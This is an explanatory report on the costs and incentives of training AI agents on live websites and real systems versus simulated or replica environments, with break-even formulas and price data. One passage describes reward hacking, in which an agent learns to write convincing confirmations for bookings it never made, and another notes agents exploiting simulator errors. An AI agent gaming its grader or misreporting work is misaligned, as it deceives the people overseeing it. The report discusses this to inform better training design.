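# Costs and incentives of training agents on the live world versus in simulation

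## What is the difference between simulated, live and unsandboxed training?

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as clicking on a web page, running a command, closing a gripper or turning a steering wheel. Developers improve agents largely through practice. The agent acts, a scoring procedure rates the result, and the developer adjusts the agent to make better-rated behaviour more likely. The agent can practise on the real system it will later work on, or in a simulation of that system. Developers also decide how far the agent's actions can reach, for instance by cutting a computer off from the network or fencing in a robot. Simulating an environment is different from enclosing it, though people often confuse the two.

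### One task, many attempts

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer tells an agent to book the cheapest double room in Lisbon for two nights in May. The agent receives a screenshot of a travel site, clicks the search box, types the city, picks the dates, sorts by price, fills in the form and confirms. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and the developer keeps a record of it for training. A grader, which may be a short program or a second language model, then scores the attempt 1 if the site's database now holds the right booking and 0 if it does not.

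An environment is whatever the agent acts on during training, together with the rules that decide what each action does. A task is a goal set in an environment, with a grader that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, use the words in much the same way, though they warn that usage varies. In one of their examples, the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates on a clone of Airbnb. The environment is the site, its listings and the code that runs after each click. Finding that listing is one task, and a single environment of this sort can support hundreds.

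Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, formally describe an environment by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a). This function gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. An observation function determines how much of the state the agent can see. They count the scoring rule as part of the environment, whereas Barber and Denain attach the grader to the task.

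Graders can be very simple. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes a task on a copied apartment-listing site, where the agent must sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio by price and name the first one. A few lines of code run the same query on the copy's data, and the agent passes if its answer includes the name returned. But graduate students who checked a sample of the paper's automatic graders judged only 76% of them correct.

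The scores then have to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, had their web agent attempt each task five times and compared the attempts with one another. If R is the score of a rollout, its "advantage" is

A = (R − mean of the five scores) / (standard deviation of the five scores).

With two successes and three failures, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each success gets +1.22 and each failure −0.82. The update makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. Every step of a rollout gets the same credit, so a pointless detour on the way to a correct booking is also reinforced. Averaging out such accidents takes many rollouts, and the main training run used about 54,000. If all five attempts succeed or all five fail, their rewards are the same,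 so Yang and colleagues discard the group.

The comparison also assumes that the five attempts faced the same problem. If the first rollout books the last double room, the second starts from a different position. Developers therefore need a reset, which returns the environment to its starting state. In the copied websites of *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), the software restores a fresh working database from a read-only original before every attempt. Developers can't reset a live travel site, and it also changes independently of the agent's actions. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *WebGym* that a shop's home page may display different products on each visit, so the same sequence of actions can end differently.

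This kind of training strengthens whatever the grader rewards, so a weak grader can lead to reward hacking, where the agent scores well by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. For example, if the grader reads only the agent's closing message and never checks the database, the agent may learn to write convincing confirmations for rooms it did not book. Yang and colleagues saw a version of this when they used a small general-purpose model as the grader. Scores rose during training, but success on the test tasks fell well below that of agents trained with better graders.

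### From physics engine to open road

Environments vary widely in how much of the real system they contain. The most artificial kind is the physics engine, a program that computes how bodies move, collide and rub against each other. It lets a developer practise with a simulated robot instead of a physical one. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, note that current engines can simulate thousands of robots at once.

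The counterpart for web agents is the replica site, a working copy of a website or application built for training. *WebHarbor* (2026) offers 153 of them, with 448 tasks that involve a booking or another transaction. A purchase on one of these sites changes only a local database. The sites include only what the tasks need, with approximations or static stand-ins for features like interactive maps and real-time tickers.

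A developer can also record a real site. In *WEBLICA*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) capture all the traffic between browser and website during a session, then replay it with the network cut off. Some details, such as timestamps and session tokens, differ on every visit, so the replay software has to ignore them when it looks up the stored response. The replayed pages are the site's own, so they look exactly right. But a recording works poorly for tasks that change stored data, such as making a booking, so Kar and colleagues had a coding agent write new sites for those tasks.

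A learned simulator, also commonly called a "world model", replaces the site with a model trained to predict how an environment responds. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that generates the environment's next response from the interaction history and the agent's latest action. If the agent taps "Buy Now" on a phone screen, the model generates a plausible checkout page.

Coding agents mostly practise on real software inside a container, an environment that gives programs their own file system and restricts their access to the rest of the machine. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek runs up to about 380,000 such containers at a time in one cluster. The agent edits real code repositories, installs packages and runs the tests.

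In live training, the agent meets systems that other people use. *DeepResearcher* (2025) trained an agent on the live internet with read-only access, so it could send search queries and read pages but had no tool for filling in forms. *OpenWebRL* gave its agent 13 browser tools, including clicking and typing, on real websites. These tools don't separate reading from acting, since the same click tool that opens a menu can also submit an order. A robot learning in an occupied home or a car learning in traffic also acts on the world with its full abilities.

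In simulated training, an agent learns from actions taken in a substitute for the system it will later work on, such as a physics engine, a replica or recorded site, or a learned simulator. In live training, it learns from actions taken on the real system, with its real users, objects or traffic. Training on code in a container is hard to classify, because the software is real but nobody else is using it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* classifies this case as "Real RL" and calls a running terminal a "live, real-world environment". The word "real" seems fair, but "live" could be confused with training on a system that other people are using, such as a website with customers.

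### Real or simulated, contained or not

A sandbox is a technical boundary that stops an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. In unsandboxed training, the agent's actions can change systems or affect people outside the developer's control. Neither definition depends on whether the environment is real, so real and simulated environments can each be sandboxed or unsandboxed, which gives four combinations.

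| | Contained | Uncontained |
|---|---|---|
| Real environment | Software: an agent repairs a real code repository in a sealed container | Driving: a car learns on a public road |
| Simulated environment | Robotics: a robot arm practises grasping in a physics engine | Software: an agent practises on a replica travel site, but its container has an open internet connection |

In the bottom right cell, the copy of the travel site is harmless, but the agent can leave it if the machine that hosts the copy can also reach the internet. Containment can also be partial. On DeepSeek's platform, the developer sets network rules for each sandbox, and a sample configuration from Huang and colleagues allows downloads from the main Python package library but blocks the JavaScript one. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, a separate component that the agent cannot modify controls the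 network restrictions. Read-only internet access is also partial containment, because the agent's queries reach other people's servers but it cannot buy or post anything.

The top left cell also includes training outside software. For example, a real robot arm that practises on real objects inside a locked cage is training live. It may break the objects or itself, but it cannot hurt a passer-by.

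Much of the literature merges the two questions. *TimeWarp* (2026) follows the field's custom of dividing web environments into "simulated environments and live web", which leaves out containment. The word "sandbox" causes more confusion, because engineers also use it for any isolated space in which a program runs. Yang and colleagues describe their live-web training as "sandboxed execution". Each rollout had its own isolated browser, so a crash or a stale cookie in one attempt could not affect another, but the websites were real. *OpAgent* (2026) uses "hybrid sandbox" for a mixture of self-hosted sites and the open web, although the open-web part is not sandboxed in the sense above.

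An agent can learn from live data without acting on any live system. Kar and colleagues made their recordings from real websites, and the Qwen team trained its simulator on more than ten million logged interactions with real environments. An agent that later practises against the recordings or the simulator learns from live data indirectly, so "we train on real-world data" can describe a fully sealed set-up.

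### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the performance an agent loses when it moves from the simulator to the real system, measured as its average score in simulation minus its average score in reality. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this from the "reality gap", the difference between the two environments themselves. The distinction is useful because a crude simulator can still produce a good agent, provided the agent's behaviour does not depend on the details the simulator gets wrong.

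Gripping an object is a standard example in robotics of how simulation differs from reality. Simulators commonly reduce contact to a few points and a simple friction rule, but real materials deform and slide, so a grip that always holds in simulation may let a real cup slip. Few simulators also model how a robot's battery voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors. Training can widen the gap between simulation and reality, because an agent scored by the simulator may learn to exploit its errors.

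In driving simulations, people are the difficult part to imitate. Simulated humans tend to follow preset paths with a few basic reactions. A car that has practised only among pedestrians who stop at the kerb could learn to pass crossings without slowing down, which would be dangerous if a child ran out.

*WebHarbor* tested four existing web agents on its replicas of websites and on the corresponding live sites. The agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 percentage points higher on the replicas. Some of the difference arose because live pages had changed since the tasks were written and some sites block automated visitors, not because the agents lacked skill. On another live test set, bot detection stopped about 38% of the tasks.

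One common remedy is co-training, or training on a mixture of simulated and real data. Simulation provides most of the practice, and the real data corrects some of the simulator's errors.

### What a cost figure refers to

Training changes the agent's weights. Testing, or evaluation, runs the agent in the same way to measure how good it is. Huang and colleagues describe the two as nearly the same process in their system, except that test results do not update the model. In deployment, the agent works for actual users, and its weights normally stay the same unless the developer later trains on records of that use.

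The three activities can take place in different environments. In *ProMMSearchAgent*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on a stored copy of Wikipedia and then tested it with live web search. Someone who saw only the test might think the agent had learned on the internet. Yang and colleagues ran their training rollouts in their own browser containers, but for their official test scores they used a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. The fee for that service is therefore a cost of testing a web agent, not of live training.

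A fixed cost is what the developer pays once to set up a source of training experience, such as the cost of building a replica site. The marginal cost is what the developer pays for each further rollout, which for a web agent is mostly computing time. A fair comparison has to combine the two. An external cost is harm or expense that falls on people other than the developer. For example, if an agent practising on a live travel site holds a hotel's last room overnight for a guest who does not exist, the hotel may lose a sale.

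## How can the cost of simulated and live experience be compared?

A simulator usually costs a lot to build and little to run. A live system already exists, so the developer pays only for each attempt. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how much practice the agent needs.

### A break-even formula

Suppose a developer wants the amount of learning that N live rollouts would provide. If each live rollout costs c, live training costs N·c.

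A simulator costs F to build and s for each rollout. The agent usually learns less from a simulated rollout than from a live one, because some of what it learns doesn't carry over. Let k be the number of simulated rollouts worth one live rollout. With k = 1.5, for example, three simulated rollouts do the work of two live ones. Simulated training then costs

F + N·k·s.

The two costs are equal when

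N = F / (c − k·s).

Simulation is cheaper than live training only above this number. The developer saves c − k·s by replacing one live rollout. If k·s is at least as large as c, the developer saves nothing, and the simulator never pays for itself, however long training runs.

In an example with invented numbers, a replica site costs $20,000 to build, a simulated rollout costs $0.02, a live rollout costs $0.10 and k is 1.5. Replacing one live rollout then takes $0.03 of simulation and saves $0.07, so the developer recovers the $20,000 after replacing about 286,000 live rollouts. The building cost is roughly realistic, since Barber and Denain cite around $20,000 for a website replica. One of their interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, which would raise the break-even point to about 4.3 million live rollouts.

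The break-even point also depends on k. If k were 3, it would rise to 500,000 rollouts, and at k = 5 the simulator would never break even. Developers can only find k by experiment, and it differs between websites and robots.

N covers every use of the simulator over its lifetime. The main training run by Yang and colleagues used about 54,000 rollouts, well short of the 286,000 needed to break even, but developers rarely train only once. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) tested 1,370 combinations of settings such as the learning rate. With that many combinations, about 209 rollouts each would be enough to break even. However, each replica replaces practice on only one site. An agent can visit a thousand sites on the live web without anyone building anything, while a thousand replicas at $20,000 each would cost $20 million.

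### When other people bear part of the cost

So far the formula contains only what the developer pays. Now suppose that each live rollout also causes an expected $0.10 of harm or expense to outsiders, another invented figure. Writing e for this external cost, the break-even point for society as a whole is

N = F / (c + e − k·s) = 20,000 / 0.17 ≈ 118,000.

The table compares three sizes of project.

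| Live rollouts to be replaced | Simulation | Live training, cost to developer | Live training, cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $21,500 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| 200,000 | $26,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 400,000 | $32,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |

Live training is cheaper for the smallest project and simulation is cheaper for the largest, whether or not outsiders' losses are counted. In the middle row, training live saves the developer $6,000 but costs outsiders $20,000, leaving society $14,000 worse off. The same conflict between the developer's interest and society's arises at any scale between 118,000 and 286,000 rollouts.

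A poor simulator widens this range. At k = 6, a developer would never build the replica, because it would spend $0.12 on simulation to replace a $0.10 live rollout. Society would still come out ahead after 250,000 rollouts.

An expected cost of $0.10 per rollout could mean that every rollout wastes a few seconds of somebody's time, or that one rollout in 100,000 causes a $10,000 loss. In the second case, a developer who ran 50,000 rollouts would have about a 61% chance of causing no loss, and could easily conclude that the rollouts were harmless.

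The calculation also assumes that simulated rollouts harm nobody, which is true only if the simulator is sandboxed. A real robot arm in a locked cage has an e close to zero even though it trains live. The gap between private and social break-even therefore comes from unsandboxed training, and a developer who can contain the real system can close the gap while still training on it.

### Time, grading and a changing world

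The formula includes money but not time. Simulated robots can practise in parallel and faster than real time, while a real arm makes its attempts one after another. Websites fall in between, because a developer can open many browsers but sites limit how quickly visitors may send requests. If a live rollout takes five minutes, 286,000 of them would take 993 days in one browser and about ten days in a hundred browsers running in parallel. Simulation also involves a delay, because engineers must build a replica before anyone can train on it.

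Simulators can also save time by being smaller than what they simulate. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes the running time for each training task as proportional to the number of attempts, the number of steps per attempt and the execution time per step. Very small synthetic versions of machine-learning tasks cut the execution time more than 13-fold.

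Grading also differs. A grader can check a replica's database, but on someone else's site the developer sees only what a visitor sees and often has to rely on a model to judge the screenshots. Yang and colleagues trained a small judge model that agreed with the larger GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of held-out rollouts.

Grading errors of that size raise the cost of training. If a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, the average score gap between successful and failed attempts shrinks from 1 to 0.8. On a task that the agent solves half the time, the developer needs about 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many rollouts to get an equally clear signal. In the example, this is like raising c from $0.10 to about $0.16, which lowers the developer's break-even point from 286,000 to about 158,000. Systematic errors are worse, because extra rollouts only reinforce the wrong behaviour. Replicas can have systematic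 errors too. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

The live world also changes during training. *ShopGym* (2026) identifies this as an obstacle to reproducible training on real shopping sites. If a developer changes the learning rate and the success rate rises from 60% to 65%, the new setting may be better, or the shop may have simplified its checkout that week. In a simulator, the developer can test both settings on identical tasks. The researchers who compared 1,370 combinations of settings did this by fixing each task's random seed, the number that determines its random details.

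But a frozen copy goes out of date as the real site changes. This raises k, and the developer eventually has to pay part of F again. If a replica lasts a year, training has to break even within that year.

c is also not necessarily constant. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn from people, such as health apps that choose when to send a notification. Someone who receives too many badly timed messages may delete the app, which ends the experiment for that person. Live practice of this kind gets scarcer as the developer uses it, and the developer can't buy an unlimited amount, however large the budget.

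### Buying the same ticket 64 times

Resets should be considered separately because, for some tasks, live training is unworkable without them at any price. *TAPO* (2026) describes the usual method, which compares a group of attempts that start from identical states. A group is useful only if its scores differ.

For an agent that succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

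1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

Five attempts give a useful group 94% of the time when the agent succeeds on half its attempts, but only 10% of the time when it succeeds on 2% of them. At that 2% success rate, 64 attempts give a useful group 73% of the time, and 128 attempts do so 92% of the time. The tasks from which the agent has the most left to learn therefore need dozens of attempts, which helps explain why people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks with at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts.

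Now suppose the task is to buy the cheapest seat on a particular flight. At $150 a seat, 64 successful attempts would cost $9,600, but the larger problem is that the attempts interfere with each other. If the airline has ten seats at that fare and the first ten attempts buy them, the eleventh fails however well the agent performs. Training would then discourage the same clicks that worked the first ten times. Running all 64 attempts at once wouldn't help, because they would compete for the same ten seats.

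Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, reject real websites for training agents because login requirements, rate limits and unrepeatable states stop developers from setting up, inspecting or resetting them. They built 94 mock web applications in which every session has its own data, so parallel attempts can't see each other's changes. Developers can also choose the starting state, so the same mail program can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. Live sites don't offer this control, so an agent may take a long time to encounter a rare situation.

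*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, sets a firm rule that an agent whose actions have real side effects should train on a sandboxed copy, a mock system or a "dry run" that doesn't carry the actions out. During training, the agent tries actions that nobody anticipated, and on a live system it could "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m."

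The argument is much weaker for tasks that only involve reading. Sixty-four searches for the same fact barely affect a website, and Yang and colleagues successfully compared groups of live attempts. Developers can also use methods that learn from a single attempt. For example, they can compare the result with a second network's prediction of how well the attempt should go, but that network also needs training and careful tuning.

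Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, studied office and research assistants that get one attempt at each task and one piece of feedback. They found that learning from the single attempt left better approaches undiscovered, so they saved a snapshot of the files before the task and later ran extra attempts in isolated copies. The model scored these attempts itself, using the feedback on the original as a guide. This improved the assistants more than the single-attempt method did, although another model played the user. The approach works because a folder of files is easy to copy, so the "simulator" takes almost no work to build. It would not work for an environment that can't be copied, such as an airline.

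### Dividing a budget between two sources

A developer can combine simulated and live experience. Research on "multi-fidelity" methods studies how to divide a budget between a cheap, inaccurate source and an expensive, accurate one. An early robotics example, *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar, 2017), used a chain of increasingly accurate simulators so that a ground robot would need fewer real samples.

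One well-understood method uses simulation to remove luck from live results. After each live rollout, the developer runs a simulated twin from the same starting state, with the same random choices by the agent. If the twin does better than the simulator's average, the live rollout was probably lucky too, and the developer corrects for it. Let X be the live rollout's contribution to the training update and Y its twin's. The corrected value is

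Z = X − a·(Y − average of Y),

where a sets the size of the correction and additional simulated rollouts supply the average. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, prove that Z has the same expected value as X, so an inaccurate simulator doesn't push the training in the wrong direction. With the best choice of a, the variance of Z is 1 − ρ² times that of X, where ρ is the correlation between X and Y. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance. The simulator has to be resettable to chosen states, but the live system does not.

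The extra simulated rollouts cost money too. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) gives the best split of a fixed budget. For two sources with a positive correlation, the number of simulated rollouts per live rollout should be

r = √[(c/s) · ρ²/(1 − ρ²)].

Compared with spending the whole budget on live rollouts, this split multiplies the variance by

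[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ·√(s/c)]².

Simulation is worth buying only if this number is below 1. At the earlier prices of $0.02 per simulated rollout and $0.10 per live rollout, that requires a correlation above about 0.75. At a correlation of 0.9, the best ratio is about 4.6 simulated rollouts to one live rollout. A budget of $1,000 then buys roughly 5,200 live and 24,000 simulated rollouts, which give an estimate with 30% less variance than spending the whole budget on 10,000 live rollouts. *Recursive rounding of sample size estimation for multi-fidelity Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that at this split, the last dollar spent on either source reduces the variance by the same amount.

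External costs also change this calculation. If each live rollout costs society $0.20, simulation becomes worthwhile at a correlation of about 0.57, and the best ratio at a correlation of 0.9 rises to 6.5. A developer who ignores harm to outsiders will therefore use too many live rollouts, even after building a simulator.

A crude simulator can be useful if it is cheap enough. *Multifidelity linear regression for scientific machine learning from scarce data* (2024) mentions successful engineering uses of models with a correlation of only 0.38. By the formula, a model with that correlation must cost less than about 4% as much as the accurate one to be useful.

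These results also show that a constant k is a simplification. Even with unlimited free simulation, this method can't reduce the variance below 1 − ρ² times its original value. At a correlation of 0.9, one live rollout combined with simulation can replace at most about 5.3 live rollouts, so the developer always needs some live practice. Training entirely in simulation avoids that limit, but the developer then has to accept the simulator's errors.

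In practice the developer has to estimate the correlation from a few expensive rollouts. Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to a widely used training algorithm, giving up the guarantee of no bias to keep the correlation high. They first tested it with an accurate simulator and a crude one, assuming that the accurate one cost ten times as much per rollout. The version that divides a budget beat training on the accurate simulator alone in all 16 settings. They then trained a real robot arm to pick up a cube, with 320 real attempts in each run. Success rose from 40% to 91.7% with simulation added, and to 55% with real attempts alone.

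In their comparisons, versions without checks on the correction often made the estimates noisier, sometimes by a factor of more than 1,000. Simply pooling the two kinds of data worked very well for a four-legged robot, whose simulated skills transferred easily, but gave no clear benefit for a humanoid.

A simulator may be valuable even when the behaviour learned in it fails in reality. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about the environment, an agent that learns how to explore in a simulator can then need exponentially fewer real samples. A single value of k doesn't describe this benefit well, because the simulation makes live practice more productive instead of replacing it.

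Simulators can also improve with use, as when a developer keeps calibrating a learned simulator. *Beyond Static Bias* (Lu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a simpler problem, choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Its rule is to keep using the cheap source as long as that source's error is likely to fall enough, but to limit the extra spending to the price of one accurate measurement. In the cost model, k falls over time, so a developer who judges a simulator by its first results may abandon it too early. The rule requires a known limit on the simulator's error as its use grows, which a developer may not have for a new simulator.

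## What does it cost to train web agents on copied sites and on the live internet?

A small model's attempt at a task on a real website uses about a cent's worth of computing time, while a working copy of one website costs about $20,000. The one-cent figure leaves out the search fees, grading costs and blocked attempts that live training also involves, and at least one large AI laboratory has bought hundreds of copied sites despite the price.

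### The price of a copied site

Most sales of training environments are private, and the best public figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews in early 2026. They cite a price of $20,000 for a replica site, a figure from SemiAnalysis' industry report *RL Environments and RL for Science*. The $300,000 price for a faithful copy of Slack comes from a single interviewee. Environment companies hire overseas developers to copy the interface of a site such as DoorDash or Uber Eats, then sell the replica to a lab for a one-time fee. OpenAI bought hundreds of these replicas to train and develop ChatGPT Agent.

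The tasks, with their graders, cost extra. Several interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare, complex software tasks reaching $20,000. At $200 to $2,000 each, 200 tasks for one site would cost $40,000 to $400,000, far more than the site itself. The range covers programming and office work as well as browsing, so simple web tasks may cost close to $200. Even at $200 each, 200 tasks would add $40,000 to the cost of a $20,000 site. That would triple the break-even point in the earlier example, from 286,000 to about 857,000 live rollouts, if tasks for the live web were free.

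Two founders of environment companies independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A company that sells the same environment to several laboratories can spread the cost of building it across them, while an exclusive buyer presumably has to pay for the sales the company gives up. Some laboratories build environments themselves, which avoids the sellers' margins and keeps their training plans secret.

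These sums are small compared with what the laboratories spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Five hundred replicas at $20,000 each would cost $10 million, or about 0.05% of that.

They also cite a news report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Actual spending may have been much lower. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and expects laboratories' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Wing VC has an interest in this market because it led an investment round in an environment maker (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

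By late 2026 computing budgets had grown further. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, a total that presumably includes the cost of serving customers. Even the full $1 billion for a year of environments would be about a tenth of that quarter's spending. The environment prices date from early 2026, and Barber and Denain expected the market to change considerably within a year.

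### Do cheap tasks waste compute?

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that laboratories should pay more for each task. They wrote the piece for Mechanize, a company that builds training environments and would gain if laboratories took the advice. Their argument starts from what it costs to practise on one task:

- 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50 per attempt
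- $7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run
- $480 × 5 training runs = $2,400 over the task's lifetime

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the assumed length of one attempt is 500,000 tokens. If a laboratory spends $2,400 on computing for a task, it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on building the task, because the model learns almost nothing from a badly built one.

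In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that a typical attempt took about 100,000 tokens, which gives $480 over a task's lifetime. The $2,400 figure comes from their assumption that attempts would become five times as long within a year. They used the $15 price that customers then paid for text written by Grok 4, because a laboratory could sell the same computing time instead of training with it. This overstates the cost for a laboratory with spare capacity. Providers also usually charge less for text that the model only reads, such as the web pages and program output that make up much of an agent's transcript.

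A simple formula can test the rest of the argument. Let q be the price of a task, C the computing spent on it and u the share of that computing that teaches the model something useful. The cost of a fully useful task's worth of training is then

(q + C) / u.

Suppose, using invented shares, that half the computing is useful on a $200 task and 90% on a $2,000 task. If C is $2,400, the effective cost is $5,200 for the $200 task and about $4,900 for the $2,000 task, so the more expensive task is slightly better value. If C is $480, the effective costs are $1,360 and about $2,760, so the $200 task costs about half as much. The effective costs are equal when C is $2,050.

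Erdil and colleagues are right that good tasks become more valuable as computing costs rise. But their prediction that spending on tasks will rise in proportion to spending on computing doesn't follow from this. It depends on how much paying more for a task improves it, and they give no measurements of that.

*WebGym* provides some evidence from the live web. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o turn existing task collections into nearly 300,000 tasks with grading criteria. At $200 each, these would have cost $58 million. An agent that practised only on the easy tasks reached a 36.9% success rate on unfamiliar websites, against 35.0% for one that practised only on medium tasks. Removing half the subject areas from another training mixture lowered its best result from 34.5% to 31.0%. Large numbers of cheap, varied tasks therefore worked well. But the agent was a small model that attempted most tasks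 only once, so C was a few cents at most. The formula favours cheap tasks when C is that low, so the result may not carry over to the largest models.

Erdil and colleagues also predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Roughly six months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees were still quoting $200 to $2,000.

A $20,000 replica site that supports 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each task. If the laboratory then spends $2,400 on computing for each task, the replica accounts for only 4% of the combined cost.

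### Recorded and generated copies

At Apple, Kar and colleagues avoided paying developers to build each copy by recording real sites and having a coding agent write others.

To record sites in bulk, they automated the search for request details that change between visits. A model browses the site while the software stores the traffic, and a replay then shows which requests aren't matched to their stored responses. The system compares these with the original requests and writes site-specific rules for which details to ignore. It keeps a recording only if an agent can complete the task with the network cut off.

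This produced 15,600 recorded environments with matching tasks. The final check removes any task that the recording agent couldn't do, so the collection probably leans towards easier tasks.

For the generated sites, Kar and colleagues first had a model list the skills that web tasks require, such as picking a date or using a map. They then gave the coding agent Claude Code one skill to cover, one of 1,160 subject areas and one of 961 visual styles. Without an assigned subject area and style, the sites looked much alike. The agent took screenshots of its pages and fixed faults until the site and its tasks worked.

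Kar and colleagues generated 2,810 sites this way and used 2,560 of them for training, with 44,227 tasks. At $20,000 each, 2,810 replicas would cost about $56 million. They don't report what a generated site cost. If each cost $100, all 2,810 would cost $281,000, slightly less than the price quoted for one faithful copy of Slack.

The products aren't equivalent, though, because the generated sites have no server and store information only in the browser. A generated shop can store what is in the basket, but it has no real stock system or other customers. Quality also varies between producers. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that people "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning they let a model write the site without checking it properly.

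Using local copies of websites, with no network delays or animations to wait for, cut the time per action from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds. Training overall became only 30–40% faster, because the model still needs time to choose each action and the developer still has to grade the attempts and update the weights. If total training time fell by about a third, waiting for pages had originally taken up a little over a third of it.

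This speed-up saves more time than money. One training step of 1,024 rollouts took about 28 minutes on eight B200 GPUs, the chips that run the model. That is about 13 GPU-seconds per rollout, down from perhaps 20 on live sites. Even if a B200 cost $5 an hour, the saving would be about one cent per rollout.

Copies that include a working server cost more to run, because parallel attempts need separate databases. In *WEBSERV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping site from WebArena, a widely used set of self-hosted websites. With ordinary container software, each copy took about nine seconds to start and 6.8 GiB of storage. Their system cut this to 1.8 seconds and 28 MiB by storing only the data that differs between copies. Two hundred copies would then need about 5.5 GiB instead of 1.3 TiB, and one large machine could run them all. Running costs are therefore only a minor argument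 against using copies. On the live web, the website's owner pays for the corresponding server work.

### The computing bill for live practice

In *WebGym*'s speed test, Bai and colleagues collected 1,800 live rollouts, averaging 13.2 steps each, in 30 minutes on 24 H100 GPUs. That is 12 GPU-hours in total, or 24 GPU-seconds per rollout.

Two repeat training runs that began quite differently had reached about the same success rate after 24,000 rollouts, which would take 160 GPU-hours at the measured speed. Training continued beyond that point, and 36,000 rollouts would take 240 GPU-hours.

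The cost table in *ZEROSEARCH* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) implies that Amazon's cloud service charged about $1.48 an hour for an A100 GPU. At that rate, 24,000 rollouts would cost $236 and 36,000 would cost $354, or about one cent per rollout. The H100 is newer and generally costs more to rent, but even at four times the A100 rate, 36,000 rollouts would cost about $1,400, or 7% of the price of one replica site.

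The estimate excludes the cost of the computing needed to update the model's weights, because the speed test involved no training. It also excludes the cost of the judge and of the 128 ordinary processors that ran the browsers.

The judge may well cost more than the agent. GPT-4o, the judge, went through the screenshots one by one to find the relevant ones, then checked every required fact and the final answer. It also looked for signs that the site had blocked the agent. An average rollout on an easy task needs about 17 calls to judge, so 24,000 rollouts would need roughly 400,000. If each call cost half a cent, which is only a guess, judging would add about $2,000. A developer can avoid much of this cost by training a small judge, as Yang and colleagues did, or by checking the database of a replica site.

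Research also takes many runs, about ten for Bai and colleagues' comparisons. If each had used 36,000 rollouts, the GPU time would have cost about $3,500 at the A100 rate and the judge about $31,000 at half a cent per call. A complete live research project can therefore cost more than a replica site, mainly because of grading.

The one-cent figure also depends on good engineering. Simple systems move a group of browsers forward together, so one slow page holds up the others and leaves the GPUs idle. With 64 processors running the browsers, such a system took 264 minutes to collect 1,800 rollouts, against 48.6 minutes for *WebGym*, which lets each browser proceed independently. The slower system uses about 211 GPU-seconds per rollout, which costs nearly nine cents, close to the $0.10 assumed in the earlier break-even example.

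### Search fees

Agents that do research usually get their search results from a company that charges for each query. Sun and colleagues at Alibaba tried to avoid these fees by training a language model to imitate a search engine. The model writes five short results for each query. The developer can instruct it to make the results useful or misleading, and so make practice harder as the agent improves.

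Their example is a 12-hour training run with about 64,000 searches, or one per rollout. They priced real searches at SerpAPI's rates. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a much lower rate from another service, Serper, which charged $1 per 1,000 searches. The table applies both rates to the same run.

| Source of search results | Cost of 64,000 searches |
|---|---|
| Real search through SerpAPI | $587 |
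| Real search through Serper | $64 |
| Simulated, 14-billion-parameter model on four A100s | $71 |
| Simulated, 7-billion-parameter model on two A100s | $35 |
| Simulated, 3-billion-parameter model on one A100 | $18 |

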